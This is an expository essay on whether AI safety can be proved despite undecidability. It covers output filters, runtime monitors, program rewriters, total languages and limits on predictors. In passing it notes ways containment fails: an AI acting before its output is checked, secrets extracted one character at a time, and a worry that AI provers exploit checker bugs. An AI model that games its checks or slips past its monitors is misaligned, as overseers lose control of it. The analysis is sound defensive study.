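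The program does run forever. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's AI model Claude, released a proof of the hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof came with no conventional paper. Alpöge wrote it in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Its 17 million lines are probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written. So the program was hard to verify because nobody had found the proof, not because no proof existed.

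No general formula can predict from a program how long a proof of its safety has to be. Suppose a computer could calculate, for any program P, a number b(P) such that whenever T can prove P safe, it has a proof of at most b(P) symbols. We could then write a program Q that calculates b(Q) and checks every possible proof up to that length. If Q finds a proof that Q is safe, it performs the forbidden act. Otherwise, it stops.

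If the search succeeded, T would have proved the safety of a program that misbehaves, which is impossible if T proves only true statements about programs. So the search fails, and Q is safe. But Q's run is finite, so T can prove that Q is safe by going through it step by step. By assumption, Q's safety then has a proof of at most b(Q) symbols, which Q would have found. This is a contradiction, so b doesn't exist. Builders can't assume that a small program will have a manageable proof. They do better to start from the reason a design should work and write the program to fit it.

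Programs that are merely very hard to predict can be written by accident, so CSER was a little too relaxed when it argued, in its 2021 response to the containment paper, that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle "takes deliberate effort". That seems fair for machines like the one that searches for a contradiction in set theory. But a beginner could write, as an exercise, a program that takes any positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Whether this program always stops is the Collatz problem, which mathematicians failed to solve for more than eighty years.

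### Checking a proof that nobody has read

Alpöge's proof also tests, on a large scale, the idea that a user can check a proof without finding or understanding it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the day after the proof, certified it as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) Dozens of people had compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted it. The checkers worked on an inert copy, so any malicious code hidden in the original couldn't interfere with them.

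The volunteers also checked that Alpöge had proved the right statement, since a valid proof of the wrong one would have been worthless. They put the hypothesis in a separate file that depended only on Mathlib, and used two independent tools to confirm that he had proved exactly that statement. Experts had examined Mathlib's version of the hypothesis long before. A proof of friendliness would need the same check, but there is no vetted statement of friendliness to check it against.

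Lean uses a small trusted core, the kernel, to approve every proof. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and that earlier in the year people discovered a spate of them in the kernel and in other checkers. Some worried that an AI that had to produce a proof might exploit such a bug instead of doing the work. Breitner had seen no AI do this unless someone asked it to, but he thought the real remedy was a checker that had itself been proved never to accept a false theorem. He had just finished one, and the volunteers used it on Alpöge's proof. The proof of the checker is relative to set theory, so it still rests on assumptions people have to accept.

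Choosing a design that can be verified is now more practical in one respect, because AI can produce enormous proofs that people can check within a day. The builders still have to find a design for which the theorem they need is true.

### Has the quantifier only moved?

A common objection is that this reply leaves the original problem in place, because it only replaces "for every program" with "for every state of the world". The builders may have only one program to judge, but it has to behave well in every situation that could matter.

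A single fixed program can give rise to an undecidable question. Let U be a program that runs any program D it is given as input, and opens a valve if D instructs it to. No algorithm can decide, for every D, whether U will open the valve. So considering only one program isn't enough to answer the theorems if that program is U.

But the builders don't have to decide the question one input at a time. They can look for a single theorem that covers all inputs together, such as

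T ⊢ ∀D (A never opens the valve on input D)

where A is the AI they plan to build. The small program for absolute values has a proof of this form, and it covers infinitely many inputs. For U the statement is simply false, because some inputs do open the valve. Now change U so that no instruction in D can reach the valve, and call the result U′. A proof that U′ never opens the valve needs to look only at how U′ carries out each type of instruction, and it holds for every D. It is still undecidable on which inputs U′ stops. A system that can run any program whatever can therefore have a provable safety property, provided that the property doesn't depend on what those programs eventually do. (The proof says nothing about whether U′ might print a message that persuades somebody else to open the valve.)

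CSER instead denied that a superintelligence has to run arbitrary programs. It argued that engineers could build an AI that doesn't, and that the problems people want solved aren't arbitrary either. Alfonseca and colleagues had quoted the example of a disciplined person who can carry out any computation with paper, pencil and rubber. CSER used the same example to argue that we don't call people unpredictable in principle because of this ability, since they have reasons for the calculations they choose to do. It also doubted that a machine that systematically ran arbitrary programs would deserve to be called superintelligent.

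This is a good answer to the claim that every superintelligence must be unverifiable. It is less helpful to someone designing an AI that writes and runs new programs, because the builders can't examine code that doesn't yet exist. "It will have sensible reasons for what it runs" is a prediction about the AI that needs its own support. The builders could make the AI behave like Necula and Lee's kernel, running a new program only if it comes with a proof that it obeys a fixed policy. They could then prove that every program the AI will ever run obeys the policy, without knowing what those programs are. But the AI couldn't run a program without finding such a proof, however useful and harmless the program was. CSER also conceded that an AI whose behaviour is predictable in principle may be far too complex to predict in practice, and called unintended consequences "a great potential source of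 risk".

The complaint is strongest when the specification is about outcomes in the outside world. Suppose an AI must never do anything that leads to harm, and somebody shows it a machine that will run a program M and release a poison if M ever stops. The machine is safe to switch on only if M never stops. An AI that must switch on every harmless machine and no harmful one would therefore have to solve the halting problem, whatever its own design. Builders can instead program an AI to follow the rule "never switch on a machine without a proof that it is harmless", and they can verify that it does, because the rule concerns what the AI does with the evidence it has. But the AI will then leave some harmless machines switched off.

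## Which restrictions make safety provable, and what do they give up?

Builders who want a proof of safety can restrict what their AI does, how long it runs or which language they write it in. Some restrictions give up almost nothing, while others rule out useful programs. One of the least limiting is to make the AI finish each answer, then test that answer before it takes effect. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) includes this test in a general proposal for safe design.

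One proposal is to make alignment come from a system's architecture, since no verifier can judge arbitrary AI systems. Builders would assemble the system from parts they have already proved aligned, make sure it always halts, and wrap it in a filter that replaces any unacceptable output with an acceptable one. The filter has the strongest guarantee of these measures, and its proof takes only a few lines.

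### The output filter

Melo and colleagues define acceptable behaviour with a program J, called a judge function. J takes an input i and an output o, and returns 1 if o is an acceptable response to i and 0 if it isn't. An AI system M is aligned in this sense if J(i, M(i)) = 1 for every input i.

Suppose that M always halts, and that for every input i the builders have a fallback s(i), an output that J accepts for i. The filtered system F is:

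```
def F(i):
    o = M(i)
    if J(i, o) == 1:
        return o
    return s(i)
```

F is aligned. If J accepts M's output, F returns that output. If J rejects it, F returns s(i), which J accepts by the choice of s. M, J and s all halt, so F always returns one of these two outputs, and J(i, F(i)) = 1 for every i.

The proof assumes nothing about M except that it halts, so M could be a huge neural network that nobody understands or a program written by an adversary.

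The filter also leaves the outputs of an already safe system unchanged. If M is aligned, J accepts every output, the last line never runs, and F computes the same function as M. So for any halting program whose function satisfies J, some filtered program computes the same function. Builders who restrict themselves to filtered systems therefore lose no acceptable behaviour, and the only added computation is running J on each answer.

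The filter's guarantee doesn't contradict the undecidability theorems. Some programs, on an input of length n, simulate another program for n steps and give a harmful answer if that other program has stopped. No algorithm can decide, for every program of this form, whether it is safe. The filter makes them all safe without determining which ones already were. Even if a filter runs for years and never replaces an output, the builders won't know whether they needed it.

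Melo and colleagues illustrate the idea with a program that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. Training doesn't prevent it from outputting 1.3, which is not a probability. Adding a final step that changes anything above 1 to 1 and anything below 0 to 0 guarantees a number between 0 and 1. The program may still be completely wrong about the cat, because the guarantee covers only the range.

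### What the filter assumes

J has to give the right verdict on every input and output in finite time. Such a program is easy to write for "the number is between 0 and 1", but nobody has written one for "this answer will not harm anyone". Melo and colleagues call defining J the main practical difficulty. They compare their filter to Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block harmful outputs from language models. Those classifiers are trained models themselves, so with one as J, the theorem would guarantee only that the classifier accepts every output that gets through, not that those outputs are harmless.

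Even a precise rule may be impossible for any algorithm J to check. Suppose a coding assistant must output only programs that halt on every input. No algorithm can recognise all and only those programs. The builders could instead require a proof of halting with each program, as in proof-carrying code, and use an ordinary proof checker as J. The assistant would then have to withhold any good program that it couldn't prove halts.

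The filter also needs a safe fallback for every input. A chatbot can decline to answer, but no single output is always safe for a car at speed. Braking hard may be the safest choice on an empty road but dangerous in front of a lorry. If every input has at least one acceptable output, a program can in principle find one by trying outputs in order until J accepts, though the car may not have time for the search. No system can satisfy J if some input has no acceptable output.

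M must be able to affect the world only through the output that J tests. If M can send an email while working out its answer, J tests the answer too late to stop the email. J's input must also contain enough information to apply the rule. A user might extract a password by asking for one character at a time, and each answer could look harmless on its own. The builders can deal with this by including the whole conversation in J's input, but only if they anticipate the problem.

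### Do safe parts make a safe whole?

Melo and colleagues propose starting with a finite set of models proved aligned and a finite set of operations that preserve alignment. Any system built from those models with those operations in finitely many steps is then aligned, by induction on the number of steps. There are infinitely many such systems, so the method isn't obviously restrictive.

The difficulty is finding operations that preserve alignment. Feeding the output of one aligned system into another often produces a combined system that isn't aligned. Suppose the rule is that an output may differ from its input by at most 1. A program that adds 1 to its input obeys this rule. Two copies in a row turn 5 into 6 and then 7, so each copy obeys the rule but the combination breaks it. With a thousand copies, the output would differ from the input by 1,000.

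Some rules still hold when programs that each obey them are chained, with each program's output becoming the next one's input. A rule J holds under chaining if, whenever it accepts m as a response to i and o as a response to m, it also accepts o as a response to i. One such rule is that the output must be at least as large as the input. Chained programs also halt if each one always halts. A neural network with a fixed number of layers therefore always halts, because each layer does a fixed amount of arithmetic. Since other rules can fail under chaining, builders need a proof about each way of connecting the parts, as well as about each part.

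Filters can also interfere with each other. Suppose one filter requires an even number and has the fallback 0, and the next requires a number above 10 and has the fallback 11. If M outputs 3, the first filter changes it to 0 and the next changes that to 11, which is odd and so breaks the first filter's rule. A single filter that checks both rules and has the fallback 12 avoids the problem.

Loops are a more serious threat, and every AI agent has one. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Producing each token takes a fixed amount of computation, so that step always halts. But another program runs the model repeatedly until it outputs an end-of-text token, and nothing guarantees that it will. In practice, developers set a maximum number of tokens. An agent also has an outer loop, in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again until it reports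 that the task is done. Melo and colleagues add that the software around some reasoning models prolongs their reasoning by appending the word "Wait" when the model would otherwise stop.

A single step of a Turing machine is only a table look-up, so it always halts. But repeating such steps until the machine reaches its stopping state can carry out any computation, and deciding whether the repetition ends is the halting problem. If it never ends, the filter has no final output to test. The builders could have J test each pass through the loop separately, but then the guarantee would cover only single passes, and the add-one program shows that this may guarantee little about a thousand passes.

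A counter that forces a final output after N passes makes the loop halt, so the filter works again, but the system can't do tasks that need more than N passes. The limit is also easy to undo by accident. If an agent can save notes for its next run, a series of short runs amounts to one long loop.

Melo and colleagues also consider giving the AI an incentive to stop. Their preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), suggested a penalty for running too long that exceeds any reward the AI could earn. The published version gives the formula U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t), where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a penalty that rises with time t until it outweighs every reward. This incentive doesn't prove that the AI will stop. The AI could get stuck while calculating which action scores highest, or training could have given it some other goal, whereas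 a counter outside the AI works whatever its goals are.

### Checking every input

An AI system's alignment is decidable if the system is guaranteed to halt and its inputs have a bounded size. Melo and colleagues write that the guarantee of halting is enough, but it isn't when inputs can be any length. Programs that simulate another program for n steps on an input of length n all halt, yet their safety is undecidable.

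Most neural networks take inputs of a fixed size. If the input has L bits, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, and the builders could run the network on each one and apply J to the result. This is an exact test of alignment, but it quickly becomes impossible to carry out as L grows.

| Input | Number of possible inputs | Time at a billion tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 4.3 billion | 4.3 seconds |
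| 80 bits (ten characters of plain text) | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 38 million years |
| 256 bits (32 characters) | 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ | 3.7 × 10⁶⁰ years |
| 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ | 3 × 10⁴⁹⁸³ years |

Melo and colleagues suggest 2⁸⁰ steps as a rough limit on what is practical. A billion machines, each testing a billion prompts a second, could run 2⁸⁰ tests in two weeks, which would verify a chatbot for prompts of up to ten characters. More hardware doesn't help much with longer prompts. If each of the about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe had tested a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang, they would have covered fewer than 10¹⁰⁷ of the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts with 1,000 tokens.

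The filter needs only one run of J for each answer the system gives. A proof can also cover all inputs without listing them, as the proof for the small absolute-value program does. Melo and colleagues mention a middle course for neural networks, dividing the inputs into regions where the network behaves linearly and checking each region as a whole. This is one starting point for verifying trained networks, though the number of regions can also be enormous.

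### Analysis, monitoring and rewriting

Computer security researchers had a similar problem long before anyone proposed filters for AI. A web browser runs programs from strangers and must make sure they obey a policy such as "never overwrite the part of the disk that starts the computer". *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares three ways to enforce such a policy: analysing a program before it runs, monitoring it while it runs, and rewriting it before it runs.

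An analysis has to accept every program that obeys the policy and reject every program that doesn't, in finite time, so it can enforce exactly the decidable policies. "Halts within 100 steps" is decidable because the fixed deadline leaves finitely many cases to check. "Eventually halts" is undecidable, but an analysis can still exclude every program that runs forever by accepting only those that halt within 100 steps. It then also rejects the many programs that take longer to halt.

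A monitor watches each step a program takes and stops the program just before a forbidden one. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) gives the example of a policy against sending messages after reading a file, which prevents a program from passing on what it has read. The monitor needs to record only whether the program has read a file yet. If it has, the monitor stops any attempt to send. No analysis can decide for every program whether it would ever make such an attempt, but the monitor doesn't need to predict this because it checks each step as the program runs.

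Schneider proves that monitors can enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties, which are narrower than the ordinary idea of safety. These are rules that a program can break only by doing a specific bad thing, at a definite moment, that nothing later can repair. Suppose a customer pays for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else until the customer has received it, but it can't make the seller deliver, because the seller can simply do nothing. Similarly, a monitor may be able to stop an AI from doing harm, but it can't make the AI useful.

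A monitor also can't enforce secrecy. Whether a program leaks a secret depends on whether it would have behaved differently if the secret had been different, and the monitor observes only what actually happens. A monitor that can only stop programs can't enforce "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for the printer" either, because stopping a program doesn't stop time from passing. The policy is still a safety property in the technical sense, since a violation happens at a definite moment. Schneider notes that it becomes enforceable if it limits the number of steps the program takes instead of the number of seconds.

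Monitors of this kind are easy to combine, unlike the two filters that undid each other's effects. Stopping a program never breaks a safety property, so several monitors running together enforce all their policies.

Hamlen and colleagues show that a monitor must also be able to act in time. In one of their examples, a program borrows a resource and later signals that it has finished with it. The service then lends the resource to another program and can't take it back. If the first program uses the resource again, the monitor will detect this, but two programs will already be using it. To prevent the overlap, the monitor would have to block the false signal, which requires predicting whether the program will ever use the resource again, a form of the halting problem. Monitoring an AI has the same weakness wherever a harmless-looking step commits the AI to a harmful one.

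Rewriting can sometimes succeed where monitoring fails. A rewriter R turns any program M into a new program R(M) before anyone runs it. Hamlen and colleagues require two things of R:

- R(M) always obeys the policy.
- If M already obeyed the policy, R(M) is equivalent to M.

The output filter meets both conditions for programs that always halt, as long as J and a safe fallback exist. Hamlen and colleagues give another example, in which a directory contains a file whose existence must stay secret. No monitor can enforce this, because it would have to compare the program's behaviour with how the program would have behaved without the file. But a rewriter can change the program so that the secret file is missing whenever the program lists the directory. This changes nothing for a program that would have ignored the file, and it stops any other program from reacting to it. Like the output filter,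 the rewriter doesn't need to determine which kind of program it has been given.

Some policies cannot be enforced by any rewriter. Hamlen and colleagues prove this for the policy "halts on at least one input". Suppose a rewriter R could enforce it. Given any program M, we write a program M′ that takes a number j and an input w and runs M on w for j steps. M′ halts if M has halted by then, and otherwise loops forever. R(M′) must halt on some pair (j, w), and we can find one by running R(M′) on more and more pairs for more and more steps. We then run M on w for j steps. If M halts, it satisfies the policy. If it doesn't, M′ loops forever on a pair where R(M′) halts, so R changed what M′ does. R may do that only if M′ never halts, which means that M never halts either. R would therefore let us decide whether any program halts on at least one input, and no algorithm can do that.

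It would be very convenient to have a rewriter that made every program halt, since the output filter could then work on any M. That is impossible too, if the rewriter must leave alone the programs that already halt. Suppose R did this for programs that take and return whole numbers. List all such programs as P₀, P₁, P₂ and so on, and define

D(n) = R(Pₙ)(n) + 1

Suppose a computable procedure R turns every program into one that always halts, without changing what a program computes if it already always halts. List all programs as P₀, P₁, P₂, and so on, and let D be the program that outputs R(Pₙ)(n) + 1 on input n. D always halts, because R(Pₙ) does. D is itself Pₖ for some k, and since it always halts, R(Pₖ) computes the same function as D. But then D(k) = R(Pₖ)(k) + 1 = D(k) + 1, a contradiction. Any procedure that forces all programs to halt must therefore change what some programs compute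 even though they would have halted anyway. A step counter, for example, cuts off slow programs that would have finished.

### Languages in which every program halts

Builders can write the AI in a total language, in which every program halts on every input, instead of adding a counter. The simplest way to get one is to ban "while" loops, which repeat until some condition holds, and allow only "for" loops, where the program fixes the maximum number of repetitions before the loop starts.

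Every total language leaves out some functions that always-halting programs in other languages can compute. Number the programs of the language, and let E(n) be the output of program n on input n, plus one. E always halts, but it differs from program n on input n, so no program in the language computes it. An ordinary language can compute E by interpreting program n. If the total language could express an interpreter for itself, it could compute E the same way, so it can't express one.

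A language that allows only "for" loops loses only rather exotic functions. Mathematicians call the functions it can compute primitive recursive. The encyclopedia article *Primitive recursive* lists addition, division, factorials, exponentials and the nth prime among them, along with most computable functions that number theorists study. A function is also primitive recursive if some program computes it within a time limit that is itself primitive recursive. These limits can be enormous, and the language loses only functions that take longer than any such limit. The best known of these is Ackermann's function, which in its usual form has a value 19,729 digits long at the inputs 4 and 2.

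A total language also gives up little in practice because it allows an interpreter for an ordinary language to run inside a "for" loop limited to 2²⁰⁰ steps. That program can do anything a real computer will ever do, since all the computers on Earth could not carry out 2²⁰⁰ steps in the age of the universe. But the limit is also too high to help when a program is stuck in a loop. An output filter that depended on such a program would not get its answer until long after the sun had burned out. Builders need a limit short enough to wait for, and a total language doesn't provide one by itself.

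Using a total language also makes some programs much longer. According to a theorem that Manuel Blum published in 1967, for any factor chosen in advance, such as 2^(2ⁿ), there is a function whose shortest program in the total language is longer than its shortest program in an ordinary language by at least that factor. The computer scientist Robert Harper stresses this drawback in the essay *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* (2014).

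The proof is short. Let L be a total language that can at least express look-up tables, and let g(m) = 2^(2ᵐ), or any other increasing function that a computer can calculate. For some fixed number m, write a program Q in an ordinary language that takes a whole number k and does the following:

1. List every L program of up to g(m) characters, and call them p₁ to p_K.
2. If k is between 1 and K, run pₖ on k and output the result plus one.
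3. Otherwise, output 0.

Q always halts, because every L program does. Q gives a different answer from pₖ on input k, so L can express Q's function, as a table with K entries, but only in a program of more than g(m) characters. Q itself is a fixed text plus the digits of m, so for large enough m it has fewer than m characters. With m = 10,000, Q would fit on a few pages. The length of the shortest equivalent L program, in characters, would be a number with more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ digits.

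Harper's explanation for the difference is that a program in a total language must contain the reason it halts. In an ordinary language, the programmer can leave that reason out of the code and prove it separately. This keeps the code short, but the proof still adds length. If a theory T proves only true statements, then programs packaged with a proof in T that they always halt form a total language themselves. Blum's theorem therefore applies to these packages, and some short programs need an enormous one. This is consistent with the fact that there is no general formula for how long a proof of safety has to be.

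Neither drawback has to matter to someone who wants to write a particular program. The function that Q computes has no use except to prove the theorem, and Blum's theorem doesn't imply that any useful function has the same problem. For example, a language with only "for" loops doesn't allow the "while" loop that adds b to a by counting down, but a programmer can replace it with a "for" loop that repeats b times and is about the same length.

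### Safety on every finite machine

Gumbau Mezquita objects that restricting AI to finite machines that halt doesn't eliminate undecidability. Exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed machine is safe, but a general AI would need a guarantee that covers every possible finite configuration of its hardware. Gumbau Mezquita uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem to argue that no algorithm can decide whether such a guarantee holds.

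Trakhtenbrot's theorem shows that no algorithm can decide whether any given first-order sentence is true in all finite structures. First-order logic is the standard formal language for statements built from "and", "not", "for every object" and "there is an object". A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations between them, and it can represent a computer's memory over a stretch of time.

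To prove this, we can write a sentence for any Turing machine M that describes a finished run of M as a grid, with a row for each moment and a column for each cell of the tape. The top row shows the starting position, each later row follows from the one above by M's rules, and in some row M has stopped. A finite grid like this exists if and only if M halts, so "there is no such grid" is true in every finite structure if and only if M runs forever. An algorithm that could recognise every sentence that is true in all finite structures would therefore solve the halting problem.

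This is a fair criticism of the claim that finiteness and halting resolve the whole problem. But the theorem, like Rice's, rules out a method that works for every sentence, while a builder needs a proof of one sentence about one design. One proof can even cover a design that comes in infinitely many sizes. For the adder built as a chain of identical stages, the induction from k stages to k + 1 proves every size correct. The proof for the output filter doesn't depend on size either, as long as the machine has enough memory to run M, J and s.

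Induction works here because a larger adder is a smaller one plus a part that preserves correctness. The builder couldn't use induction this way on a design that changed irregularly as it grew. Trakhtenbrot's theorem also implies that, in any trustworthy theory, some sentences that are true of every finite structure have no proof. The builder therefore needs a design whose safety doesn't depend on such a sentence.

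Gumbau Mezquita demands a guarantee over all configurations because an AI that rewrites itself might turn into any of them. This reason depends on a separate argument about whether safety can survive self-modification. The builders of a system that stays the same don't need such a strong guarantee, since they can find out what hardware they are using.

Even one fixed machine may be very hard to verify. Gumbau Mezquita shows that checking specifications written in a sufficiently expressive logic is PSPACE-hard on a fixed finite structure, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Gumbau Mezquita compares this to chess, which has about 10⁴⁴ positions. A finite search would determine the outcome of perfect play, but nobody can carry it out.

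Gumbau Mezquita derives a "trilemma" from this: no verifier for all such specifications can be sound, complete and fast. The conclusion depends on the conjecture that PSPACE contains problems with no fast solution, which most complexity theorists believe. The conjecture rules out only methods whose running time grows polynomially. Gumbau Mezquita says it rules out any method faster than exponential, which is too strong because many growth rates lie between the two. The trilemma is also, again, a worst-case result. Builders choose the specification as well as the machine, so they can avoid the hard specifications. For example, a 128-bit adder has about 10⁷⁷ possible pairs of inputs, far more than the number of chess positions, but a short proof covers them all.

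Gumbau Mezquita also argues that every practical way of containing an AI sacrifices something. If the AI must attach a proof to each action, it can't take safe actions whose proofs are too long. If it may plan only a few steps ahead, it will miss the later consequences of its actions. If its only contact with the outside world is answering questions, it can't do much there. Any of these restrictions could make an AI less useful than a rival without it.

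Making safety provable doesn't always reduce what an AI can do. A system with the output filter can compute anything that a halting system can acceptably compute, its guarantee is exact, and the only delay is the time it takes to run J and, occasionally, to produce the fallback. But the filter limits the choice of rule, because it can enforce only what a program can test from an input and an output. It can enforce "The dose is below 50 milligrams", but not "The patient will be better off", unless somebody can write a program that correctly predicts what the drug will do.

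## Can a general intelligence be built within such restrictions?

A filter or a step limit may barely reduce what a system built for one job can do. But a general intelligence has to handle tasks its builders never thought of, and several writers argue that this generality makes it impossible to verify. Rice's theorem applies equally to calculators, so it doesn't support this claim on its own. Each writer therefore adds a premise about what intelligence requires.

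### Learning and proof

Mark Waser's premise is that a system can't have both unbounded learning and provable properties. This has some intuitive appeal, because a system that keeps learning will come to contain knowledge, and perhaps code, that didn't exist at the time of the proof. The proof may then seem to be about an earlier system.

Yet some systems have both. An interpreter with no instruction that can open a valve can run any program, including one that learns without limit, and still provably keep the valve shut. Let I be the statement "the valve is shut". If s₀ is the starting state and next(s) is the state one instruction after s, the proof needs two facts:

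I(s₀)

∀s (I(s) → I(next(s)))

Neither fact depends on the program the interpreter is running, so nothing the program learns can invalidate the proof. Operating systems can enforce rules in this way on programs that nobody has written yet. For example, seL4, a kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness, enforces rules about memory access.

Waser's claim is therefore false as stated, but a narrower version is true. If an interpreter passes on its program's outputs unchanged, nobody can prove that it will always obey a non-trivial rule about those outputs, because some programs break the rule. Likewise, nobody can prove that a system able to learn any behavior will never do harm, because it could learn harmful behavior.

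A system with an output filter can learn any behaviour that the judge function J accepts, and no other, so its learning is limited only where its builders intended.

They still can't prove in advance that whatever the system learns will be true. For example, we can prove that a program for fitting a straight line to any set of points will find the line with the smallest total squared error, but not that the line will predict tomorrow's point, because that depends on where the points come from. Proving that a learning system's conclusions are right, and not just how they relate to its data, requires an assumption about the world.

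### Does a superintelligence have to run every program?

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, because both its program and the world it deals with are "arbitrarily complex". They also assume that its programming language contains an explicit operation that harms humans. CSER rejected the first assumption, arguing that engineers can build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. The proof depends just as much on the second assumption.

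HaltHarm, the program in the proof, simulates another program and does harm if the simulation ends. It can do harm only if the simulation's result can trigger the harmful operation. An AI that runs arbitrary programs in a sealed interpreter, where their results cannot trigger such an operation, can satisfy the proof's first assumption and still be provably safe.

But a useful AI needs some way to act on its calculations. We might want it to model a river and open or close a dam's sluices according to the result. If the builders can state how the sluices affect the water level, they could verify that the sluices never take the water above one mark or below another, whatever the model's output. The AI could then calculate anything, but it could act only within those limits. If an emergency called for draining the reservoir, it would fail to do so.

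Alfonseca and colleagues dismissed restricted designs. They wrote that formal verification works only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, in applications such as train scheduling, and that this approach "cannot be useful to the containment of superintelligence". They expected superintelligent machines to be written in Turing-complete languages, have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as input. They thought problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change left no alternative to this design.

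The point about languages is weak. Programmers write nearly all software in Turing-complete languages, including software that is trivial to verify, such as CSER's example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and finishes. A large input isn't an obstacle in itself either, because a proof can cover infinitely many inputs without listing them. The appeal to society's problems is more serious, but Alfonseca and colleagues don't show that these problems require unrestricted computation. A climate researcher would be content with an AI that can run any program for up to a month, because a forecast that never finishes is useless.

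No physical machine fully satisfies the first assumption, because a universal Turing machine has unlimited memory. *Alan Turing's results are profound, but not relevant here* (Powell 2009), a post to the SL4 mailing list, cites a theorem that the halting problem is unsolvable only for computers with infinite memory. A machine with B bits of memory has 2ᴮ possible states. If it receives no new input and runs for more than 2ᴮ steps, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. In principle, then, running the machine for that long shows whether it ever halts, but this is almost useless in practice because even one kilobyte of memory allows about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states.

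Alfonseca and colleagues make a better point about practical difficulty, using a puzzle called the busy beaver. The task is to find the n-state Turing machine that writes the most symbols on a blank tape before stopping. Their paper gives a five-state champion that runs for 47,176,870 steps and a six-state machine that runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps. For about 40 other machines with five states, every attempt to prove that they never stop had failed. They argue that if machines this small are so hard to understand, a superintelligence with arbitrarily many states should be even harder.

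The online collaboration bbchallenge settled the remaining five-state machines in 2024, with a computer-checked proof. Even without that result, the comparison would be misleading, because finding a busy beaver requires analyzing every machine of a given size, including the hardest ones, while an AI's builders have to analyze only the machine they build. Size is also a poor guide to difficulty. An adder with a thousand identical stages is much larger than a five-state Turing machine but much easier to verify.

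Alfonseca and colleagues concede that people already run billions of programs with no formal guarantee of safety. People open phone apps without worrying, though nobody has proved that doing so won't set off a chain of events that ends in a nuclear war. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that this "practical safety" would carry over to a superintelligence, partly because learning makes a machine's behaviour harder to anticipate. The doubt is reasonable, but as they acknowledge, computability theory doesn't settle it.

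### The limits of powerful predictors

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, found a difficulty in proving that a system is intelligent. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) studies programs that predict infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. A predictor p reads the symbols so far and guesses the next one. It learns a sequence if, from some point on, every guess is right. Legg allows unlimited time, memory and data. The complexity K of a sequence or a predictor is the length in bits of the shortest program for it.

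No predictor can learn every computable sequence. For any predictor p, we can define a sequence in which each symbol is the opposite of p's guess:

x₁ = 1 − p(no symbols), x₂ = 1 − p(x₁), x₃ = 1 − p(x₁x₂), and so on.

If p always guesses 0, for example, the sequence is 1111… and p is wrong every time. A program that generates the sequence needs only a copy of p and a few extra lines. If those lines take c bits, the complexity of the sequence is at most K(p) + c. Letting p guess at random doesn't help, because the program can estimate p's probabilities and output whichever symbol p is less likely to guess. In *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*, Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008) therefore see no hope for an implementable learning algorithm that can learn any computable data.

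A more modest aim is to learn all the simple sequences. Let Pₙ be the set of predictors that learn every sequence of complexity n or less. If p belongs to Pₙ, the sequence that defeats p must have complexity above n. But that complexity is at most K(p) + c, so

p ∈ Pₙ ⇒ K(p) > n − c.

A very powerful predictor therefore can't be a short program. Legg also shows that powerful predictors exist and needn't be much longer than n bits. His construction uses a number h, which counts the programs of up to n bits that generate infinite sequences. To guess the next symbol after the first k, the predictor runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have each produced k + 1 symbols. It then copies the next symbol from one whose first k symbols match. Once k is large enough, only the h programs that generate infinite sequences produce k + 1 symbols, and any that still match generate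 the right sequence. However, no algorithm can calculate h for every n.

Legg's other main theorem is about claims of the form "predictor p belongs to Pₙ". For any consistent formal theory that can express these claims, there is a number m such that the theory can't prove any of them when n is greater than m.

1. Suppose the theory could prove this of some predictor, for a large n.
2. We write a program that searches all the theory's proofs until it finds one of a statement of the form "p ∈ Pₙ", and then outputs p.
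3. This program consists of some fixed code and the number n, so its length is a constant plus a small multiple of log n.
4. The program produces p, so K(p) can't be much larger than that either.
5. But p belongs to Pₙ, so K(p) is greater than n − c. For large n, this contradicts step 4.

Legg puts m at around 1,000 for reasonable choices of theory and programming language. A thousand bits is about 125 characters of text, so the limit isn't extremely high. He concludes that beyond some point the development of very general predictors must become mainly experimental. The same applies to agents that learn from rewards, since they have to predict which actions will bring rewards.

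Another result in the same paper makes this much less discouraging. One short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program produces the nth symbol within 2ⁿ steps, for all large enough n. After reading n symbols, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and keeps those whose output matches the symbols so far and includes the next one. It then takes the first of these programs in a fixed order and predicts that program's next symbol. Legg proves that this works, and the result also holds for much faster-growing limits, such as 2^(2ⁿ). The sequences that no short predictor can learn are therefore what Legg calls "practically impossible to compute", and an AI loses very little by being unable to predict them.

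The short predictor is too slow to serve as a design for an AI. After a hundred symbols, it would need up to about 2²⁰² steps to make its next guess, far more than any real computer could carry out. Legg's theorems don't take speed into account, so they leave open whether a predictor that is both general and fast could be proved powerful.

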